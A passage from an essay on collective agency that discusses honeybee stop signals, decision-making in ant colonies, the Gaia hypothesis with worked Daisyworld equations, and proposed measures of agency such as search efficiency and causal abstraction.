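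To find out which scouts were sending stop signals to which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural cavities and gave each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and those that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the decision the bias disappeared (185 and 210), and the signals shut down dancing in general, which probably helps to get all the scouts back before the swarm leaves. In two more swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. The difference between 213 and 24 is far too large to be chance, although the experiment used only four swarms and nobody knows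 how a scout recognises a rival's dance.

### How stop signals break a tie

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model of this process. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts that support sites A and B, and *u* the share that support neither. If both sites have the same value, *v*, then

*da*/*dt* = *vu* + *vau* − *a*/*v* − σ*ab*,

and the equation for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. The four terms stand for scouts that find site A by themselves, scouts that its dancers recruit, supporters that lose interest, and supporters that B's scouts silence. The strength of the stop signals is σ.

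The last term is identical in both equations, so stop signals remove equal numbers from the two sides. They still help whichever side is ahead. Suppose 50 scouts support A and 40 support B, and stop signals free 10 from each. A's dancers now outnumber B's by a third instead of a quarter, and there are 20 more scouts to recruit. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*d*(*a* − *b*)/*dt* = (*vu* − 1/*v*)(*a* − *b*),

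so a lead grows if *vu* is greater than 1/*v*, meaning that each dancer recruits faster than supporters lose interest. Stronger stop signals leave more scouts uncommitted, which raises *u*. For *v* above 1, a tie becomes unstable when

σ > 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)².

A σ of 2 exceeds the threshold of about 1.7 for two sites of value 3, so the swarm settles on one of them at random. For two sites of value 2, the threshold is about 3.6, so the tie persists and roughly a fifth of the scouts remain free to find a better site. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, the swarm stayed deadlocked over two poor sites, then chose a better one that its scouts discovered. Based on the model, a swarm running out of honey could accept a poor site by gradually increasing its stop signals, but no one has observed this.

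Real bees don't stop dancing at the first stop signal, and *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) reports that, in a model, a minimum threshold for stopping improves the swarm's choices. When there are more than two sites, the most important quantity is how scouts divide their time between searching and signalling, according to *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016).

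Seeley and colleagues also modelled scouts that send stop signals to every dancer alike, and found that a tie between equal sites then never breaks. This fits poorly with Levin's idea that cells merge because the signals they share carry no mark of origin. The scouts' way of reaching agreement works only if they can tell whose dance is whose, so if a swarm is one agent, its members became one while still keeping track of who had seen what.

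The same process has a close parallel in models of the brain. In one that Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed in 2001, two populations of neurons gather evidence for two alternatives. A simplified form is

*dx*<sub>1</sub>/*dt* = *I*<sub>1</sub> − *kx*<sub>1</sub> − *wx*<sub>2</sub>  and  *dx*<sub>2</sub>/*dt* = *I*<sub>2</sub> − *kx*<sub>2</sub> − *wx*<sub>1</sub>,

where *x* is a population's activity, *I* is the incoming evidence, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *w* is the strength with which each population inhibits the other. The first population to reach a threshold determines the choice. The leak corresponds to scouts losing interest, the inhibition to stop signals and the threshold to the quorum. The match is not exact, because a population of neurons inhibits its rival in proportion to its own activity alone, while a stop signal also needs a dancer to receive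 it.

Seeley and colleagues looked for inhibition between rival scouts because models of the brain contained it. This is a fairly good answer to DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge to show what the concept of agency can do, since treating the swarm as a decision-maker led to a discovery about bees. But the researchers were following a specific model of neurons, not a general idea of agency. Sharing equations with the brain also doesn't make the swarm an agent. Pais and colleagues suggest that their equations may also describe regulatory circuits inside a cell. A pencil balanced on its point also breaks a tie by falling one way or the other, although unlike the swarm it doesn't wait when both options are bad.

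### Ants alone and ants in colonies

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies, and an experimenter can give the same choice of nests to a whole colony or to one ant. A scout that approves of a nest leads a single nestmate to it, and the follower then judges the nest for herself. According to *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025), ants detect a quorum by how often they meet other ants inside the new nest. Once they detect a quorum, they carry nestmates to the nest instead of leading them.

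Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which 26 ant colonies chose between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. The ants prefer darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage. The researchers added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the first two but not clearly worse than the other. For example, a decoy as dark as the dark nest but with an even larger entrance might make the dark nest look good by comparison. A consistent chooser should ignore the decoy. Decoys do affect honeybees and hummingbirds choosing nectar, but they had no effect on the ant colonies.

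Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave this kind of choice to lone ants as well. Adding a decoy changed the lone ants' preferences but not the colonies'.

A simple rule could explain the difference. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, showed that colonies could choose as they do if each scout accepted any nest above some standard and otherwise kept searching, without comparing nests. Suppose scouts find the dark nest and the bright one equally often, and accept the dark one on 70% of visits and the bright one on 50%. They will settle on the two nests in a ratio of 7 to 5. A decoy that they accept on 20% of visits takes some scouts from both nests but leaves the ratio unchanged. Recruitment then turns the dark nest's lead into a choice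 by the whole colony. The colony may therefore be consistent because most of its ants know too little about the options to compare them. A lone ant that inspects all three nests can compare them, and a decoy distorts that comparison.

The same division of labour can also make a colony less accurate than a lone ant. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, gave lone ants and colonies a choice between a nest in constant darkness and one whose brightness the researchers varied. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than lone ants did when the two were nearly the same, but lone ants did better when the difference was obvious. Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that lone ants made the easiest choices correctly 90% of the time and colonies 80%. A lone ant visits both nests and sees which is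 darker, but if many scouts happen to find the bright nest first, the colony can reach a quorum there before news of the dark one has spread.

Colonies also cope better than lone ants with a large number of options, as *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt 2012) reported. They spend their time more sensibly too. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that lone ants took longer over similar nests, where little depends on the choice, while colonies decided faster. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, published in January 2026, colonies chose nests by brightness, height and entrance. These attributes affected how well the colonies chose but not how quickly. The study didn't test lone ants, so it can't show whether a colony is better than its members at weighing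 three attributes at once.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* points out that *Temnothorax* ant colonies avoid inconsistent choices only in some situations. The paper also mentions that the slime mould *Physarum* changes its preference between foods when another option appears. On this measure, the mould is less consistent than a colony of separate ants, even though its parts share a single interior.

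### Whose preference is it?

If adding a bad option changes what an ant prefers, it is hard to say which of the first two nests she wanted. The colony's choice stays the same, so the colony has the better claim to a preference. Someone who knew only how ants behave alone would also predict that choice badly. A reductionist could still predict it from the rules ants follow when they are together, such as Robinson and colleagues' threshold. That would not show that the colony lacks a preference, because a preference can have a mechanism, as a thermostat's goal does.

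A steady preference is some evidence that a colony has a goal, but it isn't proof, because a kitchen scale is also consistent and corrects no errors. Bees provide better evidence of error correction than ants do. When a swarm is divided between two sites, no single scout can detect the division, since each knows only the dances she has followed and the sites she has visited. Stop signals and recruitment can still end the division, depending on how good the sites are.

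An obstacle would be a harder test of the colony. Aether Mug's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* describes an experiment in which Dreyer and colleagues had longhorn crazy ants move a T-shaped load through two doorways towards their nest. The load smelled of food, and the ants tried to move it both alone and in groups. They couldn't just pull it straight towards the nest, because the T had to turn to fit through the doorways. Larger groups did better than smaller ones, even though no ant appeared to understand the puzzle's shape. With bees, an experimenter could seal the winning nest box just after the quorum and see whether the swarm resumes searching or flies to the sealed box.

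### Why the members agree

Rival scouts try hard to silence each other, but they agree on what the swarm needs and disagree only about where the best cavity is. A scout whose site loses moves into the winning site with everyone else. In this respect, a swarm comes close to what Okasha calls unity of purpose.

In *On aims and methods of collective animal behaviour*, Marshall and Reina (2024) argue that natural selection can shape a group's behaviour directly only when its members are close relatives or reproduce as a unit. Worker bees and ants mostly leave reproduction to the queen, so their genes reach the next generation through the colony's success. Selection may then favour workers whose behaviour looks foolish in isolation. In the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, individuals avoid risky food sources more than they should, but the colony forages as if indifferent to risk.

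Relatedness probably matters less here than shared reproduction. A honeybee queen mates with a dozen or more males. Full sisters have a relatedness of ¾ and half-sisters ¼, so with twelve equally successful fathers the average between two workers is about 0.29. That is well below the 0.5 of human siblings, who still have many conflicts. The scouts are united mainly because none of them is likely to have offspring of her own.

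This evidence partly supports those who tie agency to selection. It shows how the members of a colony came to work towards the same end, but not that selection is the only way to achieve this, since an electrician did the same with ten thermostats. Marshall and Reina think a decentralised system with no top-down control is unlikely to adapt to problems other than those it evolved to solve. If they are right, a colony has goals but little of the inventiveness that Levin sees in a flatworm exposed to barium.

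### Schools of fish and traffic jams

The fish in a school are mostly unrelated and each reproduces for itself, even though the school can look at least as unified as a swarm of bees. A fish gains safety by keeping close to others, and when a predator splits the school, the halves rejoin because each fish goes back to its neighbours. Each fish corrects its own position, as each of the ten separate thermostats corrected the temperature of its own room. Marshall and Reina make a similar point about flocks of starlings, in which news of a predator spreads very fast. Explaining that speed by its benefit to the flock assumes that selection acted on flocks, when it acted on individual starlings.

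That argument concerns why the behaviour evolved, though, and a group might correct errors that its members can't detect even if it didn't evolve to do so. The golden shiners that Heins simulated are a borderline case, because the school contained information about where the water was darker that no single fish had. If real schools returned to dim water after an experimenter drove them out, and lone fish released at the same spot did not, it would be reasonable to credit the school with a goal of its own.

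Nobody would say that a traffic jam decides as a single agent. When one driver on a crowded road brakes, each driver behind brakes a little harder, until a block of stationary cars forms and creeps backwards along the road. Cars join at the back and leave at the front, so the jam can outlast every car that was in it at the start. Jams also have a kind of persistence, because in heavy enough traffic a new one will form after the police clear the first. But if the police make everyone keep a longer distance, the jams stop, and no driver does anything to bring them back.

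## Gaia: can a whole that does not reproduce have goals?

A honeybee colony reproduces by splitting in two when it swarms, so natural selection can favour colonies that choose their homes well. The Earth has never reproduced, but in the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that all living things, together with the air, water and rock they affect, form one system that keeps the planet fit for life. They named it Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth.

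Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, started from the puzzle of why the geological record showed continuous liquid water even though the sun's output had risen by at least 30% since life began. A companion paper, *Homeostatic Tendencies of the Earth's Atmosphere*, argued that chance alone was unlikely to have kept temperature, acidity and nutrients at the best levels for life. It proposed that living things use energy to hold them there, so on this early view life regulates the planet for its own benefit.

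The Gaia view combines four claims: life affects the planet, the resulting feedback keeps conditions steady, selection favoured this feedback because it keeps them steady, and steady conditions are a goal of the whole. One can accept any of the first three without accepting the next, and much of the argument about Gaia arises because people offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

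### What life does to the planet

Nobody seriously doubts that life affects the planet. Lovelock became interested in the subject while thinking about how to detect life elsewhere. The gases of Mars and Venus are close to chemical equilibrium, like the fumes left after a fire, whereas *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* describes the Earth's air as tending towards a combustible mixture.

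Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, in *Life on Earth is hard to spot* (2020), estimate how much life changes the planet. Oxygen makes up about 21% of the air, but without life its pressure would be about a trillionth of an atmosphere. Carbon dioxide would be as much as 10 to 100 times more abundant. Plants and plankton take up about 1,250 times as much phosphorus as the weathering of rocks supplies, which is possible only because organisms recycle it. Life does all this with about 0.3% of the sunlight that reaches the surface.

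Life can have a large effect on the planet without helping the organisms that live on it. Oxygen was poisonous to most of the organisms alive when it first built up, and the spread of the microbes that made it may have frozen much of the planet. The geophysicist James Kirchner had this difference between large and helpful effects in mind when he distinguished several Gaia hypotheses, ranging from the self-evident to the highly speculative, in *The Gaia hypothesis* (Kirchner, 1989).

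### How daisies could control a planet's temperature

Early critics thought that regulation on this scale would require foresight, since no plankton can know that the planet is too warm. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that foresight was unnecessary. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) worked out the details.

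Only black and white daisies grow on Daisyworld. A surface's *albedo* is the fraction of sunlight it reflects, which is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare ground and 0.75 for white daisies. The planet's albedo, *A*, is the average of these, weighted by area. Its temperature, *T*, is the one at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

σ(*T* + 273)<sup>4</sup> = *SL*(1 − *A*),

where *L* is the brightness of the sun, *S* is the sunlight that arrives when *L* = 1, and σ is a physical constant. Black daisies are warmer than the planet's average and white ones are cooler. To a good approximation, a patch with albedo *A<sub>i</sub>* has the temperature

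*T<sub>i</sub>* = *T* + 20(*A* − *A<sub>i</sub>*),

so black daisies are always 10 °C warmer than white ones. The growth rate, β, of both kinds follows the same parabola:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>.

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. Finally, the area *a* that one colour covers changes according to

*da*/*dt* = *a*(*x*β − γ),

where *x* is the share of the planet that is still bare and γ, the death rate, is 0.3. A colour spreads while *x*β is above 0.3 and shrinks while it is below.

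For both areas to stay constant, the two colours must grow equally fast. Since one is 10 °C warmer than the other, they can do this only at equal distances from the peak, with black daisies at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C. Their growth rate is then 0.918, so the bare share must be 0.3/0.918, or about 33%. None of these figures depends on the sun. Only the mixture of colours does:

| Brightness, *L* | Black cover | White cover | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without life |
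|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

As the sun brightens by half, a lifeless planet warms by about 30 °C, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5 °C.

Suppose the brightness jumps from 1.0 to 1.2. Before the mix of daisies changes, the planet heats up to nearly 36 °C. The black daisies, at about 41 °C, stop growing, while the white ones, at about 31 °C, still grow at three-quarters of their top speed. White daisies spread into the ground where black ones die, so the planet reflects more light and cools.

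The Daisyworld model shows that living things can regulate a planet without foresight. No daisy senses the planet's temperature, and Watson and Lovelock note that the system has no physical reference temperature. The daisies' growth curve provides something like a reference, but it applies to each daisy's own patch. Some regulation inside bodies may work the same way. *Daisyworld and physiological rein control* compares the daisies with pairs of opposed influences, each pulling in only one direction like a rein on a horse, and finds that both arrangements control a variable robustly.

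*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the biologist Ford Doolittle thinks the regulation in the Daisyworld model is "baked in". The daisies that cool the planet also cool themselves, so heat automatically favours the colour that reduces it. Watson and Lovelock had tried changing this by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, which then cooled the planet although they were still warmer than the white ones. The white daisies died out, but the black ones kept steadying the temperature. Regulation in the model depends instead on daisies growing best at an intermediate temperature. Whether they warm or cool the planet, they eventually bring it to a temperature that slows their own growth.

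### Does life steady the real Earth?

Watson and Lovelock called the step from Daisyworld to the Earth "rather tenuous", so the claim that feedback keeps the Earth steady needs other evidence. Nitrogen in the sea is a good example. Some microbes can turn nitrogen gas into a form that other organisms can use, but this takes so much energy that it benefits the microbes only where usable nitrogen is scarce. As they add usable nitrogen to the water, they lose this advantage, which limits their spread. If more phosphorus washes in from the land, these microbes do well for a time and usable nitrogen rises to match.

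Climate has its own feedback. Carbon dioxide in rainwater reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in sediment. Warmth speeds up the reaction, which removes more carbon dioxide and so cools the planet. This would happen without life, but Lenton and colleagues say that organisms greatly strengthen it. Because plants do badly outside a fairly narrow range of temperatures, their involvement also narrows the range within which the feedback holds the climate.

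Other feedbacks amplify changes. Lovelock accepted this, and counted the oxygen crisis as an upheaval that Gaia had survived. Kirchner objected that if both stability and upheaval confirm the hypothesis, no observation could count against it, and asked, "Is there any possible behavior which is not Gaian?" Lenton and colleagues answer that people get cancer and are still self-regulating organisms. They are right that a few failures don't refute regulation, but a doctor can predict how a healthy body will respond when its temperature rises. Gaia is testable to the extent that someone makes such predictions for the planet, as one can for nitrogen in the sea.

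Kirchner (2003) also argued that two Gaian claims contradict each other: that organisms stabilise their environment, and that they change it in ways that benefit them. Organisms that improve conditions for themselves multiply and change conditions further, which is the opposite of stabilising feedback.

Daisyworld's equations support part of this. Suppose that only white daisies exist and that *L* is 1.2. The first few live at about 36 °C, which is too hot for them. As they spread, they cool the planet, grow better and spread faster. They keep spreading after they reach their best temperature, until they cover 58% of the planet and have cooled themselves to about 13 °C, more than 9 °C below that optimum. The daisies therefore improve their environment at first and stabilise it later, at a point where any further spread would hurt them. So the early claim that life keeps conditions at an optimum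 doesn't follow from the fact that it keeps them steady.

The long record of liquid water is weaker evidence of regulation than it looks. Suppose a thousand planets started with life, conditions on them wandered at random, and just one stayed habitable by luck. Anyone who evolved there would find an unbroken record of habitable conditions. Measured feedbacks don't have this problem, because they show what happens when a quantity changes.

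### One planet and no offspring

The best-known objections concern natural selection. In 1981 Doolittle pointed out that a species that harmed the planet might not suffer the consequences for thousands or millions of years. Long before then, mutants that benefited from the harmful behaviour would have replaced the rest of the species.

Richard Dawkins, in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), objected to Lovelock's talk of purposes, such as the suggestion that plants make oxygen because it benefits life as a whole. His argument, as Meynell and Lopez (2025) set it out in *Gaia*, is that a body regulates itself well because its ancestors left more offspring than rivals that regulated themselves badly. For the Earth to have acquired its regulation this way, there would have to be many dead planets whose regulation had failed, and successful planets would have to reproduce.

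Dawkins's argument is sound, but it doesn't affect the claim that feedback steadies the Earth, because the daisies needed only ordinary competition on a single planet. Cheats are a harder problem. A grey daisy with the albedo of bare ground would do nothing to control the temperature. While black and white daisies share the planet, grey ones would live at exactly 22.5 °C and outgrow them both. But if greys took over when *L* is 1, the planet would warm to 26.9 °C, where white daisies grow faster than grey ones, so some white daisies survive. With all three colours available, the temperature stays between 20 and 25 °C as *L* rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

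The outcome changes if regulation puts the regulators at a disadvantage. If making pigment slowed a daisy's growth by a tenth, grey daisies would displace white ones when *L* is 1, and the planet would return to 26.9 °C. Doolittle's objection thus applies to sacrifices for the planet's sake, but much of what life does to the planet involves no sacrifice. Plants release oxygen as a by-product of capturing energy, and a plant that stopped capturing energy would starve. In Lenton and Lovelock (2001), the daisies' albedo could mutate, and natural selection among them extended the range over which they regulated temperature.

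### Selection among things that last

Doolittle later changed his mind. His *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019) argues that he and Dawkins were wrong to think that selection requires reproduction. Selection can also act on things that merely differ in how long they last, which is called persistence-based selection. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 things each have a 50% chance of perishing in each period, while the other 100 have a feature that cuts the risk to 10%. After five periods, about 28 of the first group and 59 of the second remain, so the share with the feature has risen from 10% to 68% without any reproduction. The survivors also have more time to acquire more protective features.

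This still requires rivals, and Doolittle finds them in the distant past. All present life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), a single organism or species. LUCA had contemporaries whose descendants have all died out. Each of these lines formed a *clade*, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade can't reproduce, because any descendant is another part of it. But it can last longer if its species are numerous, varied and widespread, and if they recycle one another's nutrients. Doolittle concludes that global feedbacks could have the purpose of keeping the planet habitable, just as the heart and blood vessels have the purpose of supplying the body with oxygen.

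The argument's weak point is that LUCA's rivals lived on the same planet. If LUCA's descendants had steadied the climate, their rivals would have benefited too, and a shared benefit can't explain why one clade outlasted another. Doolittle's list of possible reasons for LUCA's success includes more stable genetic material and a better genetic code, which have nothing to do with climate. An effect on the planet could be selected in this way only if it helped some organisms more than others.

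Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) simulated such a case in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects on the Earth system*. The team included Babcock and McShea, who accept a ball in a bowl as minimally goal-directed. An essential nutrient has three forms, and four species, A to D, convert one form into another. Each species includes individuals that carry out its reaction and others that don't. The nutrient can be recycled through A and B, or through C, D and B. By-products of A and B together use up a reservoir in the climate system. When the reservoir runs out, the climate changes abruptly, which suppresses species C.

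The outcome depended on the length of each climate step. When it was ten times as long as a biological step, the climate changed and the route through A and B displaced its rival, but nothing changed when it was twenty times as long and all other settings were the same. Boyle and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Natural selection within the species did not favour the reactions of one route over those of the other, except in some cases where it strongly favoured the reactions in C and D, which still went extinct.

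A sceptic could say that cycles exist because organisms release by-products, some of which feed back on other organisms, and that selection between cycles adds nothing. Boyle and colleagues' best answer is that changing only the climate settings changed which cycle survived, so one can't predict the outcome from selection within species. They also suggest a real example, in which oxygen-producing photosynthesis made most of the planet uninhabitable for older cycles that worked without oxygen. But they estimate the chance of all the necessary events coinciding at only about 1 in 20, and limit the idea to rare upheavals.

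Even if they are right, the result gives little support to the belief that life regulates the planet for its own benefit. The winning cycle outlasted its competitor by making the climate worse for it, and the average nutrient level fell. Selection for outlasting a rival can favour harming the rival as easily as keeping the environment good for life.

### Redescribing the planet

Pierrick Bourrat, who later proposed the relocation test with Barron, looks for selection inside Gaia instead. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

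Δ*Z̄* = Cov(Ω, *Z*) + E(ΩΔ*Z*).

*Z* is the trait and Ω is how much each member grows relative to the average. The first term measures how far members with more of the trait outgrow the rest, and the second measures changes in the trait within members. If Gaia is the only member, there is no other member to outgrow, so the first term is zero and selection explains none of the change in the trait.

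Bourrat then divides the planet into four equal ecosystems, one white (albedo 1) and three black (albedo 0). The white one doubles in size, two black ones stay the same size, and the third dies out. The planet's albedo rises from ¼ to ½. In the equation, Ω is 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the first term is 2/4 − ¼ = ¼, the whole change. Selection among ecosystems therefore accounts for all of what had looked like one planet changing by itself.

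This answers the objection that a single planet can't have features produced by selection. It leaves open whether those features benefit the planet, because the same equation would apply if the white ecosystem had spread by poisoning its neighbours. Bourrat acknowledges that the equation can't explain how the system avoids collapse. He explains that partly by variety, since a cheat would have to invade every habitat on Earth, and partly by *sequential selection*, in which life repeatedly disturbs the planet, nearly dies out and recovers, until it happens on an arrangement that is stable and therefore lasts. This can happen on a single planet, provided life never dies out completely.

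Arthur and Wilkinson support the Gaia hypothesis and agree that persistence matters, but they think trying to call it Darwinian is a distraction. A theory of the planet must be consistent with natural selection, just as it must be consistent with gravity, but natural selection doesn't have to explain the planet. They also criticize Doolittle for saying little about the physical environment and ignoring decades of simulations. In one simulation, microbes in a flask reproduce and mutate by simple rules, and nutrient recycling emerges although nobody programmed it.

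Their criticism is fair if the aim is to explain why the Earth is stable. But Doolittle also wants to justify saying that its feedbacks have a *purpose*, and a simulation in which recycling emerges doesn't settle whether recycling is the system's purpose. In *The Gaia hypothesis revisited* (2025), de Castro and Lauer try to avoid extending natural selection. They argue that systems that use up energy tend to grow more complex and join into larger wholes, with Gaia as the largest. But a hurricane also uses up energy and organises itself, so they would need another reason to think the planet is more like an animal than a storm.

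### Forests, termite mounds and lakes

The same four claims apply to ordinary ecosystems, which are easier to experiment on. Early in the twentieth century, the American ecologist Frederic Clements compared plant communities to individual organisms. The English botanist Arthur Tansley disagreed, and in the 1930s he helped popularise the word "ecosystem" as an alternative, according to Atmos' *Gaia Complex*.

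The Amazon rainforest helps produce the rain it needs to survive, because its trees release water vapour that falls again as rain. The forest maintains itself this way while it is large, but the feedback amplifies changes in both directions, so it doesn't correct losses. If people clear part of the forest, less rain falls and more trees may die. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects a drop in temperature by turning the heater up.

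A termite mound is a better candidate than Gaia for a whole that has goals. The mound regulates the oxygen, carbon dioxide and temperature that the termites live in, so Lenton and colleagues say that a biologist studying how one termite breathes has to study the whole mound. Termite colonies also compete and reproduce by founding new colonies, so they have the evolutionary history that Dawkins asked for.

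Lakes fall somewhere in between. If researchers removed a lake's main nitrogen-fixing microbe, and another species took over and returned nitrogen to its former level, the lake would have reached the same state by different means. Doolittle has suggested that cycles in general persist in this way while the species that carry them out change. Similarly, the species in the human gut differ a good deal between people but do much the same jobs. However, any microbe that can fix nitrogen has an opportunity in water that is short of it, so the new species need not be there for the lake's sake.

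### Does a goal need a history?

Dawkins and Doolittle agree that a purpose needs a history of selection, though they disagree about whether the Earth has such a history. This requirement is attractive because it distinguishes what a part is for from what it merely does, and explains how a part can fail at its job. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive.

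Meynell and Lopez reply that the Earth could be an organism without being a *Darwinian individual*, which is a member of a population that reproduces and passes on its traits. They compare it to a human together with their gut microbes. The microbes help keep the person healthy, but people pick them up from many sources instead of inheriting them all from their parents, so the combination has no single line of descent. On this view, something is an organism because its different parts work together to keep it going, and a part's function is just its current contribution to the larger system.

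The comparison with the gut supports them, but this notion of function is very broad. Oxygen contributes to forest fires as well as to breathing, and one could call either its role in some larger system. Meynell and Lopez would count only contributions that keep the whole going. They would then need to show that the planet's parts are integrated enough to form such a whole, and they acknowledge that the planet may lack the organisational closure that some theorists demand.

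The cybernetic definition doesn't mention history either. If a salamander formed by pure chance, identical in every molecule to an ordinary one, it would have no ancestors but would regrow a lost leg just as well. It would be odd to say that the ordinary salamander's tissues were correcting an error but the chance salamander's were not. So a history of selection doesn't seem necessary for having a goal.

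But if any present regulation is enough for a system to have a goal, far too many systems have goals. A lifeless planet with rain and silicate rocks would also cool itself after warming, and few people would say that it had the goal of staying cool. A stricter test is to block the system's usual means of regulation and see whether it finds another. Daisyworld fails this test. If a blight killed every white daisy when *L* is 1, the black daisies would shrink from 27% of the planet to about 15%, but the temperature would still settle at about 32 °C, which is 5 °C hotter than if the planet had no life.

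The Earth has many more species and ways to warm or cool itself than Daisyworld, so it might regulate its temperature better. A system's history is evidence about its goal, though a system doesn't need a particular history to have one. Human bodies have spare ways of controlling their temperature, such as sweating and moving blood towards the skin, and people who lacked them would often have died before having children. If selection never favoured planets with spare means of regulation, there is less reason to expect the Earth to have them, and researchers have to look for each one.

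## Can degrees of collective agency be measured?

A good measure of agency would give honeybee swarms high scores and rocks and crowds low ones, for a reason that one could state in advance. That would answer much of the permissiveness objection, because a concept that comes in measurable degrees can cover a great many things without treating them alike. Chis Ciure and Levin propose comparing a system with one that searches blindly. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond ask instead whether a group responds to changes as one rational agent would. (Researchers have mostly applied a further measure, synergy, to groups of language models.)

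### Counting the cost of a search

Search efficiency, *K*, is

*K* = log<sub>10</sub>(*C*<sub>blind</sub>/*C*<sub>agent</sub>),

where *C*<sub>agent</sub> is the average cost at which the system reaches its goal, and *C*<sub>blind</sub> is the average cost for a searcher that chooses at random among the same moves. The cost can be time, energy or the number of steps. If a random walk takes a million steps and the observed path takes a thousand, *K* is 3. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each further point means a tenfold saving.

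To calculate *K*, a researcher has to specify the problem space in more detail than before: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are ruled out, how the system rates its states, and how far ahead it looks. The comparison is fair only if the blind searcher has the same moves as the system and each move uses the same amount of resources for both.

Chis Ciure and Levin start with *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. They estimate that an amoeba wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths, while one following the signal takes 100 seconds, which gives a *K* of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random walks halves the estimated time for random wandering and lowers *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00.

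That difference is small, but other choices matter more. These amoebae usually crawl at about 10 micrometres a minute, so the direct journey should take closer to 600 seconds, which would reduce *K* to about 1.5. The score also grows with distance. Over 1,000 micrometres, blind wandering takes a hundred times as long but the direct journey only ten times as long, so *K* rises by 1 even though the amoeba behaves the same way.

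Their other case is the flatworm that grows a barium-proof head. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts change in activity. Chis Ciure and Levin suppose that ten of these have to change together, and there are about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> seconds to try them all. The worms took 37 days, or about 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

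They call this estimate conservative, but nobody knows whether ten genes have to change, and *K* depends on that number even though the worms' 37 days stay the same. If five genes were enough, *K* would be about 8.6. If two were enough, the blind search would take about 45 days and *K* would be 0.1.

The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that a partly correct one brings no benefit. If each correct change relieved a little stress, cells that kept whatever helped would find the answer without trying most of the combinations, yet they would still get an enormous *K*. Worms that had inherited a general remedy for overexcitation would get one too, even though evolution had done the searching.

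Chis Ciure and Levin accept that the quality of *K* depends on its baseline. For a small piece of brain, they ask whether the random walk should move through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, since each choice gives a different score. They rightly consider it a virtue of *K* that researchers must state such choices openly. Two laboratories that agreed on a problem space could use *K* to compare two strains of amoeba. But comparing the flatworm's score of 21 with the amoeba's 2 means very little, because the scores come from different problem spaces.

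Another possible baseline is human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments, counts the moves a system needs on first contact and compares them with the number people need. This works well for comparing machines with people, but there is no human baseline for tasks people can't do, such as regrowing a head.

For a collective, the most useful baseline might be the same members working separately. Suppose a blind search for a nest takes a million steps, ants searching separately take 10,000, and the colony takes 100. The colony's *K* is 4, with 2 from the ants' individual abilities and 2 from their working together. An aggregate would score zero on the second part, however clever its members were. *K* can be split this way because the logarithms of successive ratios add, but neither the amoeba nor the flatworm calculation separates the whole from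 its parts.

### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues build the comparison between a group and its members into their definition. They use *causal games*, which are diagrams of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player wants. A causal game also specifies how each player's strategy would change if other parts of the game changed. A player is an agent with a certain goal if its strategy is the best one for that goal whatever the rest of the game is like.

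To test a group, a researcher needs a detailed model with all the members, a simple model with one agent in their place, and a way to translate between them. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if two routes lead to the same answer. One can intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and let the simple model predict the outcome:

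*P*<sub>members</sub>(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P*<sub>group</sub>(*V*′ after ω(*y*)).

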